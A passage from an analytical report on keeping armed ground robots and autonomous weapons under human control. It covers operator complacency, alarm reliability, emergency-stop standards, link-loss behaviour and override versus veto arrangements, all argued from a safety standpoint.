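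People who tried the combined job in a simulator had the same trouble. They found fewer targets with the gun when they also had to manage a robot, and the fewest when they had to drive it by hand. They did worst at finding targets through the robot's camera when the robot was semi-autonomous, spotting only 53% of them. They may have been complacent, since a robot that drives itself is easy to leave alone, but the gunnery was also taking their attention, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

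A follow-up experiment gave the gunners a reliable aid that signalled the direction of hostile targets by vibration and on the screen. They hit more targets and did better at their other tasks, but they noticed fewer neutral targets, which the aid did not signal. According to Chen and Terrence, this was probably because they looked at the gunner's view less. This is worrying because the neutral targets represent people a gunner must not shoot. Although the aid had made no mistakes, the gunners had apparently begun to take the lack of a signal to mean that nobody was there.

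One remedy is to hand control back to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as an established way to prevent complacency and reproduces the effect in a computer model. A robot operator could, for example, drive one stretch of each supply run by hand. This would take some time and cause a few extra driving errors, so quiet stretches of the route would suit it best.

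### False alarms and missed faults

Researchers distinguish between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which in this work means taking no precautions while it is silent. Frequent false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because people stop believing the alarm. Frequently missed faults should mainly reduce reliance, because people have to keep checking for faults themselves, which leaves less attention for anything else.

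The evidence for this division is mixed. In one experiment that Chen and Terrence cite, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, apparently because people lost trust in the whole system. By contrast, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a study of cockpit alerts, found that pilots complied less as false alerts became more common but did better at their other task. With four false alarms for every miss, their accuracy also improved. The researchers concluded that designers can justify more false alarms because misses have such serious consequences.

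Chen and Terrence suspected that differences between people might explain some of the conflict. Their participants worked as gunner and robot operator at the same time, using a targeting aid prone to either false alarms or misses. People who reported good control over their attention did worse with false alarms, while those who reported poor control did worse with misses. This makes sense if the first group could check for themselves and found false alarms distracting, while the second relied on the aid to know where to look. If the result holds for turret alarms, no single setting would suit every operator.

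The numbers of false alarms and misses in these experiments were much closer to equal than they would be with an armed robot. The alarm in the example above gives 999 false alarms for every miss (4,995 to 5), so the result for pilots at 4 to 1 gives little reason to accept that alarm.

Designers should also be careful about relying on a single figure for reliability. A review that Chen and Terrence cite found that an aid with a reliability below about 70% was worse than no aid. The alarm in the example classifies 95% of movements correctly, well above that threshold, yet 98% of its alarms are false. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, a thesis on aided target search, found that the reliability an aid needed varied substantially with the result the researcher measured. Participants' ratings of trust and workload changed less than their performance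 did, so they may not have noticed whether the aid was helping.

### Trust scores and actual use

A US Army experiment casts doubt on how much operators' stated trust affects what they do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 active-duty military aviators did several simulated flying tasks at once. They could automate four of the tasks, either by switching the automation on themselves or by accepting a prompt to do so. The automation was 70% or 90% reliable.

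The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology, and rated the automation on the standard twelve-statement trust scale. Those with a higher general tendency to trust rated the automation higher, but neither measure predicted how they used it. Aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high, and they switched the automation on more often for tasks that changed constantly, such as tracking.

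With only 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. It also measured how aviators used automation that was mostly working, which is different from stopping a gun. Still, the workload result gives commanders who worry about over-reliance a good reason to look at how busy their operators are, regardless of how much trust the operators report.

Doing without automation can also lower performance. Among the aviators, a 10% increase in the time they used it was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher. Using it more did not make the work feel easier, so an operator who takes over needlessly may not notice if her performance drops.

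### Learning to leave robots alone

Two expert operators in Australia became less inclined to intervene after watching their robots work without them. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports on 16 search-and-rescue missions modelled on a US government contest in which teams of robots look underground for objects such as backpacks and mannequins.

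Four of the missions were hour-long cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards. The other twelve were half-hour runs on an outdoor course, with three or four tracked and four-legged robots. In six of these, the operator could direct the robots or steer them by hand, while in the other six he could only start them and confirm the objects they found. Safety observers followed the robots in every run and could press an emergency stop.

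The operators and robots together found 90 of 96 objects, while the robots working alone found 81. (The counts for the individual missions add up to 79, apparently because the printed total includes two objects found after time ran out.) Most of the gap came from one pair of missions in which an obstacle had narrowed a passage. The operator got his robots past it and they found 14 objects, while the robots working alone got stuck and found 7. In the other five pairs, the robots found 76 objects with an operator and 72 without one. Intervention helped a lot at the narrowed passage and made little difference elsewhere, which fits the lesson one operator drew: "leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene".

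He had learned part of this from an earlier mistake. In a cave run outside the experiment, the operators lost confidence in the software, took control, and rolled the robots over, damaging them. But leaving robots alone can also be risky. During one hands-off mission, an operator watched a four-legged robot walk into long grass and fall. The operator said he would have moved it away, though he wasn't sure that would have prevented the fall.

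Factors other than trust also led operators to intervene. One operator said that trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood than the day before, and that he felt a stronger urge to intervene. He could not tell whether his mood or a harder course was responsible. Giving operators a break after a frustrating morning could probably reduce needless takeovers a little.

"Leave them be" is good advice for search robots, but operators of armed robots should not adopt it without thinking. A fallen search robot costs money, but a swinging gun can kill someone, so the threshold for stopping the gun should usually be much lower. The search robot operators could also relax because others shared the work of keeping the robots safe. One admitted that he did not concentrate much on safety because he knew other people were watching the robots. Relying on them was sensible on the course, but an operator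 with no observer beside the robot would be complacent to pay so little attention to safety.

Robinson and colleagues counted two safety events when operators could intervene and three when they could not, which is too small a difference to show whether being able to intervene improved safety. Observers made the emergency stops, so the study did not measure how well the operators themselves would have stopped a robot.

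### Sharing control with software

Operators may also take over less when they understand what the robot is trying to do. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), 20 people guided a simulated robot through a disaster area to a victim and back. The robot could drive itself to a point on the map, or the operator could steer it with a joypad. For ten participants, only the operator could switch between these modes. For the other ten, the software could also switch, and an alarm and a spoken message announced each change.

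Each operator made the trip five times. On each trip, the researchers disturbed the robot's laser readings for 30 seconds and, at a different time, gave the operator a puzzle for 30 seconds. Each disruption temporarily made either the software or the operator worse at driving, so switching control to the other at the right time was useful.

Among the ten people who shared the switching with the software, those who felt they and the robot understood each other better took over or handed back control less often (a correlation of −0.66) and finished sooner (−0.72). Trust in the robot did not correlate with switching. The data are too limited to conclude that understanding prevents needless takeovers while trust does not. Chiou and colleagues ran about 18 such comparisons in this group, so one might look significant by chance. Trust scores also averaged 4.71 out of 5 and varied very little, so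 any correlation with trust would have been hard to detect.

Cause and effect could also be reversed. An operator whose trips went smoothly had fewer reasons to switch and might well have felt afterwards that she understood the robot. The count also included both necessary and needless switches, so fewer switches were not always better.

Trust in this group rose from 4.6 on the first trip to 4.9 on the last, and the rating for understanding rose from 4.15 to 4.8. The software seems to have worked well, so the increase is reasonable. Trust may recover more slowly after bad performance. In an earlier experiment that Chiou and colleagues describe, operators took longer to return to autonomous driving once reliability had improved than they had taken to leave it. An operator who behaves this way with a repaired robot will keep taking over for some time after it is no longer necessary.

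### Whether transparency corrects both errors

Many designers hope that a robot that shows its operator what it is doing and why will correct both too much trust and too little. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) describes plans for a firefighting robot that estimates its own reliability and explains its decisions. One aim is to increase the operator's trust without adding to her mental load. This would help an operator who trusts the robot too little, but a complacent operator needs to trust it less. The reliability estimate is more promising because it should go down as well as up.

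The experiments mostly support the hope that explanations prevent needless takeovers, rather than the hope that they help operators notice unintended movements. Frering and colleagues report that people's trust and task performance improved significantly when a robot explained why its motion planning had failed. This could well prevent some takeovers, because an operator who knows that the robot stopped at a doorway too narrow for it has no reason to try to force it through. But explaining a failure to find a path doesn't test whether people would notice a movement that should not be happening.

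*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes a better way to isolate the effect of explanations. People repeatedly chose whether to steer a robot delivering medicine or let it make the delivery by itself, which it did successfully 75% of the time. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. Comparing these messages can separate the effect of an explanation from that of an apology. However, participants chose before each delivery started, so the design concerns the decision to rely on a robot, not the decision to stop one.

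Trust can also grow without transparency. The operators in the search-and-rescue study trusted their robots more after watching them work alone, though they still could not always tell what the robots were trying to do. They also sometimes lacked information about faults. One said he couldn't tell that a robot had a motor fault until he turned to it and saw that it hadn't moved. A warning light might have alerted him to the fault, which calibrated trust could not have done.

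Information corrects both errors only if it helps the operator tell faults from normal movements. Suppose the display can add the words "no command sent" when the turret alarm sounds, and does so for 90% of real faults but only 5% of false alarms. If the message appears, the chance of a fault rises from 1.9% to about 26%, enough to justify a stop even under fire. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.2%, low enough for the operator to carry on even in training. A message that only reassured her would lower her estimate whether or not the fault was real.

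None of the experiments above tested a display like this during an unexpected turret movement. The operator would have to read the message while the gun was turning and perhaps while driving. Frering and colleagues plan to study how much explanation a robot can give before it overloads its operator. When a gun is moving, the limit is probably a few words.

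## Emergency stops on armed robots

An armed robot can remain dangerous after an emergency stop cuts its power. It can roll down a hill with its motors off, and its gun can still hold a live round. An operator who presses the button to stop a turning gun expects the robot to become harmless, as a factory conveyor usually does when its power is cut.

Factory engineers have the most detailed rules for stopping machines. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines an emergency stop as a function that a person starts with a single action to avert or reduce a hazard. The stop must always be available and take priority over the machine's other functions. Once someone presses the button, no start command may work until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine.

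Makers of armed robots in the European Union don't have to follow these rules. The EU's machinery directive requires emergency stops on machines, as the electrical manufacturer Eaton points out, but exempts weapons and machinery built specially for military use. The factory rules are still a good starting point, partly because some are hard to apply to a gun.

### Controls that are not emergency stops

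In an ordinary stop, the operator releases the drive stick and the robot brakes, and she can push the stick to drive again. The ordinary stop usually passes through the same software as the driving commands, so a fault in that software could disable both.

A pause leaves the motors powered and the software ready to continue. A semi-autonomous vehicle that has paused for an obstacle may drive off by itself when the obstacle moves, so a pause does not protect a soldier who walks up to unload the vehicle.

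A weapon safety prevents the gun from firing but does not stop the turret from moving. With the safety on, the turret could still knock down a technician, or swing the barrel towards someone before the operator takes the safety off.

With a hold-to-run control, the machine moves only while the operator keeps pressing. Letting go stops the machine but doesn't keep it stopped, because pressing again restarts it. An emergency stop button stays down once pressed, so a soldier can hit it and run for cover. The latest standard for the buttons themselves, from IEC (2026), covers only devices that latch mechanically.

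Even a latched emergency stop isn't enough to protect a technician who is loading the gun. ISO warns that an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start. For example, a colleague who doesn't know about the loading might reset the button. The technician needs an isolator, a switch that disconnects the turret motor and that she can lock in the off position. If she keeps the key in her pocket, nobody else can restore the power by mistake. The crew has to use the isolator every time it loads the gun, so the switch should be quick to reach.

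### Three ways to stop a motor

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), known as IEC 60204-1 and amended in 2021, divides stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while they slow the machine, then cuts power once it has stopped. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to slow the machine, but leaves them powered afterward. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that the dangerous movement no longer has power once the machine has stopped.

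An invented example shows why neither kind of emergency stop is always better. Suppose a turret is turning at 30 degrees a second. Friction alone would slow it by 30 degrees a second every second, and its motor could slow it five times as fast. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, so the turret coasts through 15 degrees. A category 1 stop brakes with the motor before cutting the power, so the turret turns only 3 degrees. But if a fault makes the motor keep driving the turret at its original speed, the category 1 stop doesn't cut the power until a timer runs out after 0.3 seconds, and the turret turns 24 degrees in total.

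| Stop category | Further turn if the motor obeys its controller | Further turn if a fault keeps driving the motor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15° | 15° |
| 1 | 3° | 24° |
| 2 | 3° | Does not stop |

A category 1 stop is much better if the operator has made a mistake and the turret is working properly. If a short circuit is driving the motor, the attempt at a controlled stop only delays cutting the power by 0.3 seconds, during which the turret turns another 9 degrees. A designer could get most of both benefits by fitting a brake that springs shut when the power goes off, so that the turret doesn't coast 15 degrees after a category 0 stop.

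The tracks need the same kind of brake, because one that needs electricity to grip would release when the emergency stop cut the power. Some modern motor drives have a function called safe torque off, which IEC covered in its 2016 revision. It prevents the drive from turning the motor, and does so without disconnecting the whole supply. The motor then can't hold the robot on a hill, so a robot that uses safe torque off still needs a brake.

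A category 2 stop could hold the robot in place with its motors, but only while they stay cool, as the SWORDS hill test showed. This is reasonable for a short halt, when the robot may have to leave quickly, but a poor choice for a robot that could sit on a hill for hours.

### A switch for a startled hand

A frightened operator may let go of a control or clench it. A hold-to-run button stops the machine if she lets go, but if she clenches it, the machine keeps moving.

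The three-position enabling switch stops the machine whether the operator lets go or squeezes too hard. According to DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's accident insurers, the switch is on only while someone holds it in the middle position. Squeezing it further moves it into what DGUV calls the panic position and turns it off. Standard designs also stay off while the hand relaxes back through the middle, so that the machine does not jerk forward.

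DGUV now accepts the older two-position switch, which has no panic position, only on existing equipment, though it concedes that this type may be more comfortable to hold for a long time. On the mission that Jacoby watched, the operators drove for more than four hours. An operator who had to keep a switch half-pressed for that long would probably stop the robot by accident, and might be tempted to tape the switch in place.

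The enabling switch seems better suited to the turret, which a gunner usually moves for much shorter periods. One type fits into a joystick, according to IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2020), so the gunner could hold it with her aiming hand. If automatic tracking could turn the gun only while she held the switch, letting go would also stop the tracking. To stop it, she would not have to remember which mode was on or work out why the gun was moving.

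An enabling switch protects against electrical faults only if releasing it cuts the motor's power. If releasing it only makes the main computer stop sending turret commands, a short circuit can still turn the gun. DGUV advises against sending the switch's signal over a standard data bus, the shared wiring that a machine's parts use to exchange messages. An enabling switch also cannot replace an emergency stop, because squeezing it back to the middle position lets the machine move again.

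### From the button to the brakes

A stop button on a factory machine can be wired to the power supply. On a remote robot, the stop has to travel by radio. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), known as IEC 62745, is the standard for wireless machine controls. It calls the operator's part of such a system the remote station and the part on the machine the base station. Designs differ, but a good one would work roughly like this:

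1. The operator hits the button, which latches and opens the contacts inside her handset.
2. The handset sends a stop message with the robot's identity number, a counter and a check code. The robot can then reject a message that was meant for another robot or that arrived garbled.
3. A receiver on the robot checks the message. It has its own processor and power supply, so it still works if the main computer has crashed.
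4. The receiver switches off the current that holds two relays closed. Springs open the relays, and the motors lose power. Because the relays are in series, the motors stop even if one relay has welded shut.
5. The brakes lose the current that was holding them open and spring shut.
6. Sensors check that the tracks and turret have stopped, and the robot reports this to the operator.

The separate receiver is the most important part of this design. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) treats the stop as an "abort" function that should be separate from the AI software. The guide adds that this function may need its own command path, so that one fault cannot disable both the robot's normal control and its stop. Two receivers that share an antenna or a battery would not be fully independent, because losing the shared part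 would disable both.

Independent parts also need testing, because a stop circuit can fail months before anyone uses it. If a circuit fails silently once per 1,000 hours of operation on average and the crew tests it every 300 hours, it will be out of order about 14% of the time. Testing it before every five-hour mission cuts that to about 0.25%. The test has to cover everything from the button to the brakes, since a light on the handset may show only that the handset sent the stop message.

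### The "still connected" signal

A stop message can't reach the robot if the link is dead. Designers can solve this by making the robot stop when it loses the signal from the operator's handset. The handset sends a short message several times a second, a signal often called a heartbeat, and the receiver holds the power relays closed only while these messages keep arriving. The robot therefore stops if the operator presses the emergency stop, a battery goes flat, an antenna breaks or a hill blocks the signal.

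The designer has to decide how many messages in a row must go missing before the robot stops. If the handset sends ten messages a second and the link loses one in ten at random, a robot that stops after three missing messages would halt needlessly about 32 times an hour. With a limit of five, this would happen about once in three hours, and with a limit of ten, about once in 35 years.

Waiting for ten messages takes a full second, though. In that time, a robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 2 metres, and a turret turning at 30 degrees a second turns 30 degrees, before the brakes start to work. These figures also greatly underestimate how often long gaps occur, because real links lose messages in bunches, for instance when a robot passes behind a building. A sensible compromise is to stop the gun after a third of a second, because a brief needless halt of the turret usually does little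 harm, but let the tracks keep going for a full second.

A heartbeat signal shows that the handset and the link are working, but not that anyone is in control. If the handset sends it automatically, it will continue while the operator is asleep or wounded. The handset could instead send the turret's heartbeat only while the operator holds the enabling switch.

The robot should also treat late messages differently depending on what they order. The US Department of Defense recommends considering a limit on how long safety-significant commands stay valid. A strict limit like the one on SWORDS makes sense for commands to drive, turn or fire. But a stop that arrives two seconds late is usually better than no stop, so stop messages should probably be exempt.

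### The humanoid in Beijing

A robot can be hard to stop when its controls malfunction. In August 2026, a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs. Engineers tried to restrain it but seemed unable to power it down at once, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026). RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) also describes the robot rolling on the floor, based on video from the Chinese portal Cnwest.

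The cause of the thrashing is much less certain than the thrashing itself. NDTV writes that the robot's remote-control connection "reportedly" failed, and the social-media post it reproduces uses the same word. Neither is a statement from the manufacturer. The limbs could equally have moved because balancing software was responding to a fall, or because a sensor had failed.

An off switch on a robot's body is useful only if people can still reach it when the robot moves. The robot in the video may have had one that nobody could safely reach past the flailing limbs, though some viewers concluded that it had none.

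If the link did fail, the robot may have been designed to keep its power so that it could go on balancing. A standing humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto somebody. Once the robot was lying on its back, that reason no longer applied, and cutting the power would have been much safer. A stop function that takes the robot's posture into account could handle both situations, but it would need a working tilt sensor.

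Soldiers working beside an armed ground robot need a local stop button that they can reach without crossing in front of the gun or leaning over the tracks. A button on each side of the hull would be better than one on the turret. The buttons also need protection from branches and rubble. ISO describes a protective shroud that makes accidental pressing less likely, although a button in a deep shroud would be hard to press with gloves on.

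### What a stopped robot should do with its gun

The US Department of Defense defines a safe state as one in which the risk is acceptable for what the machine is doing and where. By this definition, armed weapons are unsafe during transport but safe, "except to the enemy", while the robot is engaging a target, so no condition of the vehicle is always safe.

A preset response that suits one failure can be wrong for another. In one US Department of Defense example, an unmanned boat detected that its steering cable had snapped, went into its preset safe state, and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have ended the spinning but might have left the boat drifting towards other vessels.

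An armed ground robot needs separate safe states for driving, turning the turret and firing. The author drew up the table, assuming that people may be near the robot.

| Function | Safe state after an emergency stop | What could go wrong if the stop only cut the power |
|---|---|---|
| Firing | Firing circuit dead and trigger mechanism blocked | A live round stays in a hot chamber |
| Turret | Still and locked, with the barrel clear of people | The gun coasts, then stays pointed at somebody |
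| Driving | Still, with the brakes on | The robot rolls downhill or sits beside a fire |
| Cameras, sensors and radio | On | The operator can't see the robot or reset it |

Suppose a robot on a slope has just fired at a truck when its turret begins to drift towards two soldiers. The operator presses the emergency stop. This should cut the firing circuit first, because a heavy machine gun can fire about eight rounds in the second it may take to halt the turret. The turret should then stop, while the brakes hold the robot on the slope and the cameras stay on.

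The gun is still dangerous even though the firing circuit is dead. A 12.7 mm Browning, one of the guns the Droid carries, fires from a closed bolt, so a round normally sits in the chamber when the gun stops firing. A very hot barrel can set off that round without anyone pulling the trigger, which soldiers call a cook-off. The M249 on the SWORDS robot fires from an open bolt, so its chamber is normally empty between bursts. But its bolt fires a round when it moves forward, so a safe stop would have to hold the bolt back. In either case, the two soldiers should stay out of the line of the barrel.

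A designer could make the turret return automatically to a safe direction instead of stopping where it is. ISO allows an emergency stop to start other actions that reduce the risk, such as reversing a movement. But the robot may be unable to locate friendly soldiers, and returning the gun could sweep it across more of them. If a faulty motor caused the drift, it might not be able to return the gun. Freezing the turret seems the better default, as long as the operator can then turn the gun away.

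If a robot stops beside a burning truck, the heat could reach its ammunition, so the operator may need to drive it away within a minute or two. If resetting the robot takes a key on the hull, a soldier has to walk up to a hot gun beside a fire. A remote reset avoids this, but it also lets the operator restart a robot that nobody has inspected. The operator could reset the tracks remotely and leave the gun disabled until a technician has inspected it, but only if the tracks and gun have separate stop circuits.

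The US Department of Defense advises crews to consider a machine unsafe until they have verified, for example by visual confirmation, that it is in a safe state. A drone overhead could show that the turret has stopped and where the barrel points, but not whether there is a round in the chamber.

### One button or several

Under ISO's rules, a person should be able to press an emergency stop without first thinking about the consequences. Factory workers can do this because a needless stop loses only some production, but an operator under fire has to think first if the button that freezes the gun also halts the robot in the open.

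A separate button for the turret and firing would let the operator stop the gun and keep driving. ISO 13850 allows for this with its span of control, the part of a machine that a particular button stops. The US Department of Defense similarly recommends that designers identify which functions an abort command covers.

If the turret and hull have separate stop buttons, an operator who can't tell from the picture which one is turning would not know which button to press. A reasonable arrangement is one large latching button that stops everything, plus a smaller control under the gunner's thumb that stops the gun. If she isn't sure what is moving, she should use the large button. The smaller control could be the enabling switch she is already holding, so she would have one fewer button to find.

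Emergency stop controls should be in the same place on every make of robot. The US Department of Defense recommends common controls for functions such as manual override and ending a mission. Ukraine's units use robots from many manufacturers, and standardizing the controls may be one of the cheaper improvements available to them.

### What military safety rules require

The US military's main system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers far more than emergency stops, including autonomous weapons. Its approach is to eliminate hazards where possible and otherwise minimise the risk, according to a summary by AcqNotes.

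The US Department of Defense explains in its guide that the standard ranks protective measures by how well they work. The most effective is designing the hazard out, followed by changing the design to reduce the risk, adding safety devices, giving warnings, and using signs, training and protective equipment.

For a technician who loads a turret gun, the best measure would be a design that never requires her to stand where the barrel can point. The next best might be a metal end-stop that keeps the gun from turning towards the loading position. It needs no power, radio or human reaction. An isolator or emergency stop is a safety device, so it ranks below both. A siren that sounds before the turret moves would rank lower still, and an instruction to stay clear of the barrel would rank lowest. If Richard Young was right that nobody had fitted the end-stops on the gun at Lohatla, the army left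 out one of the more effective measures.

ISO's factory standard similarly treats emergency stops as a complementary measure that must not replace guards and other safeguards. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, describes them as a backup that should be available wherever someone might need one. An army that relies mainly on an operator's stop button is therefore using a backup as its main protection.

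Stopping a robot should take one action, but the US Department of Defense recommends that a gun fire only after it receives at least two separate messages in the right order. Each message should result from a different action by the controller, so that brushing one switch cannot fire the gun. The two messages should not both come from inside the robot. The gun should also have at least two independent safety features, and the firing circuit should have no power until someone intends to shoot. SWORDS, which needed three steps to fire, appears to have followed a similar principle.

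Several recommendations concern crews who work beside the robot. The US Department of Defense advises loading and energising weapons as late as possible. A robot should start up with its drive off and its weapons disabled, and restarting it should not cause motion that could harm the people servicing it. Designers should consider letting more than one person order a cease-fire on training ranges. A range officer who sees the turret swing could then stop it herself instead of shouting to the operator.

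A programme office can depart from these recommendations if it records its engineering reasons and the responsible authority accepts the risk. One is that the operator should be able to abort the mission "if appropriate and feasible", which a manufacturer could read as permission to leave the function out. The qualification makes sense for a torpedo that is out of radio contact, but it is harder to justify for a ground robot that works near soldiers, so a contract for such a robot should require a stop function.

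Joint safety guidelines also came too late for the designers of the first armed robots to use from the start. The defence journalist Sandra Erwin reported that the department published its first comprehensive joint guidelines for unmanned vehicles in 2007, the year the SWORDS robots reached Iraq. Before then, each service already had extensive rules of its own.

NATO has related documents, some of which the US Department of Defense cites. STANAG 4586 standardises the control systems of unmanned aircraft, and AOP-52 covers the safety of munitions software. Both can help the designer of an armed ground robot, but neither was written mainly to explain how such a robot should stop.

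### When the link drops

A heartbeat signal triggers a response when the robot loses contact, and the designer has to choose whether the robot will halt, continue its task or return along its route. People disagree about which is best because the safest response for nearby soldiers can be the worst one for the robot and its mission.

Halting when the control signal is lost protects people near the robot and makes its behavior easy for them to predict. But a halted robot may block a road, and the enemy may destroy or capture it. Halting also gives the enemy a reason to interfere with the signal, since anyone who can disrupt it can stop the robot. Coding the messages does not prevent this, because the enemy only has to keep valid messages from arriving.

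A robot that returns when it loses its link is more likely to survive, but the operator cannot stop it until the link is restored. Until then, the robot depends entirely on its own sensors and on anyone close enough to press a local stop button. Soldiers may be following in its tracks, and a vehicle may be parked on a route that was clear an hour ago. Continuing forwards has the same drawback and may take the robot further out of range.

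The US Department of Defense recommends that a robot enter a safe state after losing contact for a set time and that the operator receive an immediate warning. The robot does not have to stop. In one of the department's examples, a ground vehicle that loses its command signal drives itself to a preset point at reduced speed, using rear sensors to avoid obstacles. In another, a vehicle keeps rolling down a slope after losing contact and hits people or other vehicles, because its designer assumed that a robot without commands would stay still.

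The guide also gives personnel priority over the machine, which means the robot should halt when it is carrying ammunition past friendly troops. But if a wounded soldier is inside the robot, halting under fire endangers him, and a slow return may be safer for both people and the robot. The operator should therefore set the response before each mission, and everyone near the route should know what she has chosen. On a training range, where nobody is trying to destroy the robot, it should halt.

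What a robot should do when it loses its link depends partly on how often the link drops and for how long. Suppose the link fails on 20 missions out of 100 but comes back within 30 seconds on 18 of them. A robot that halts for 30 seconds before doing anything else would have to choose between staying and returning on only two missions. A robot in the open could still be destroyed in those 30 seconds, so the wait should be shorter where drones are overhead. Robots should also be able to distinguish a planned loss of contact from an unexpected one, as the US Department of Defense recommends. If the planned route goes behind a hill, a robot with good driving software need not stop when it loses contact there.

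The argument for letting a robot continue after it loses contact with its operator applies to driving but hardly at all to the gun. Driving can still get the robot out of danger, but if the gun keeps turning or firing, nobody can correct a mistake. The recommendation to require two firing messages should normally prevent the gun from firing, since at least one message has to come from outside the robot. But the gun could still fire if the arming message gets through just before the link fails and software on the robot then gives the order to fire. To prevent this, the arming message should expire when the heartbeat stops.

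The gun also must not fire on an old order when the link comes back. The US Department of Defense gives the example of a drone that loses contact just after receiving a command to fire. Once contact returns, the drone and its weapons should go to the state the operator expects. For a ground robot, this should mean discarding every unexecuted order to turn or fire and waiting for the operator to look through the camera and give a new one, because soldiers who were near the line of fire may have moved in front of the gun while the link was down.

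## Operator override of automated weapon functions

An operator often wants to stop one thing an armed robot is doing without stopping the whole robot. She can do this with an override, which cancels or replaces an automated action without necessarily shutting the machine down. For example, if the software starts tracking a farmer, she can take back control of the gun, aim it elsewhere and keep driving. An emergency stop is better when she doesn't know what has gone wrong.

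### Approval, veto and override

Some weapons need a person's approval before each attack. Others could announce an attack and carry it out unless someone vetoes it before a countdown ends. These arrangements differ most from an override, and from each other, when the operator does nothing. In that case, the first kind of weapon does not attack, while the second would attack when the countdown ends.

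| Control | What the operator does | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Permits an attack before it begins | The weapon does not attack |
| Veto within a time limit | Cancels an announced attack before the countdown ends | The weapon attacks |
| Override | Cancels or replaces something the automation is doing | The automation carries on |
| Emergency stop | Halts hazardous motion until someone resets the machine | The machine carries on |

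Losing the communication link has the same effect as the operator doing nothing. A robot that needs the operator's approval to fire will hold its fire. A robot that gives the operator a countdown in which to veto an attack will fire when the countdown ends, unless its designers made it cancel the attack when the link drops.

A short veto period may also be of little use. If the countdown lasts two seconds and the video and the command each take a quarter of a second to travel, the operator has 1.5 seconds to respond. That is barely more than the 1.42 seconds Sugimoto allowed for slower people to stop a robot arm, a task that didn't require them to work out whether a figure on a screen was a soldier.

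A human who approves each attack is said to be "in the loop", and one who supervises and can intervene is "on the loop". The same machine can be used either way. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still decides whether to attack. An army could presumably stop requiring that decision by changing its procedures, without buying a different drone.

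American doctrine seems to be heading that way. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting principles that the US military revised in April 2026. They describe a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present. But if the change comes, much more will depend on whether the person monitoring can step in.

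### Hard cases

An operator may be able to cancel an engagement but not recall rounds already fired. If a heavy machine gun fires eight rounds a second and the override takes effect one second after the first shot, eight bullets have already left the barrel.

With some guided weapons, operators can intervene well after launch. They can give a Tomahawk cruise missile a new target in flight (Galdorisi and Volner, 2018, *Fielding Unmanned Systems Warfighters Can Employ*). Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that explodes on its target, gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security. Operators cannot override a homing missile after launch if they have no way to communicate with it.

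*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2023), the main US policy on such weapons, classes some "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous, even though nobody can call them back. A munition qualifies if a person chose the target and the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the missile's seeker will find only that target when it switches on. This classification is reasonable, since a rifle bullet can't be recalled either. But the human control lies entirely in choosing the target and deciding to launch, so it would be wrong to count a cancel button on the launcher as control over the missile.

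An operator may also have a working override button but lack the information needed to use it. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. An operator who learns of the attack from the explosion can no longer stop it. Sometimes the operator has neither the information nor a button. Russia's V2U munition, for example, can reportedly find and attack targets by itself in places where radio control is impossible.

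Sometimes the operator has all the information and still can't tell whether anything is wrong. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may attack them individually. If nobody settled this before the launch, the operator has to decide what the order meant while the drones are searching.

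### Does an override keep a weapon under human control?

When an automated weapon function makes an error, operator override works only if the operator notices the error, she decides to act, her command arrives in time, and the result is safe.

Overrides can work, as the safety drivers in the Las Vegas cars showed. But an operator several kilometres from an armed robot has a much harder job than a person sitting in the car with a brake pedal.

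#### Noticing the error

People who consider an override sufficient can reply that the operator doesn't have to notice everything alone. A display can show which mode is on, a drone can provide a second view, and the weapon can check itself against limits that a person set beforehand. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or request further input from the operator.

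These measures should work well when a gun points outside its assigned sector, but they are much less useful when the software misidentifies something inside that sector. If the software takes a man with a shovel for a rifleman, the operator sees a box around him labelled "rifleman", even though the gun, turret and display are all working normally.

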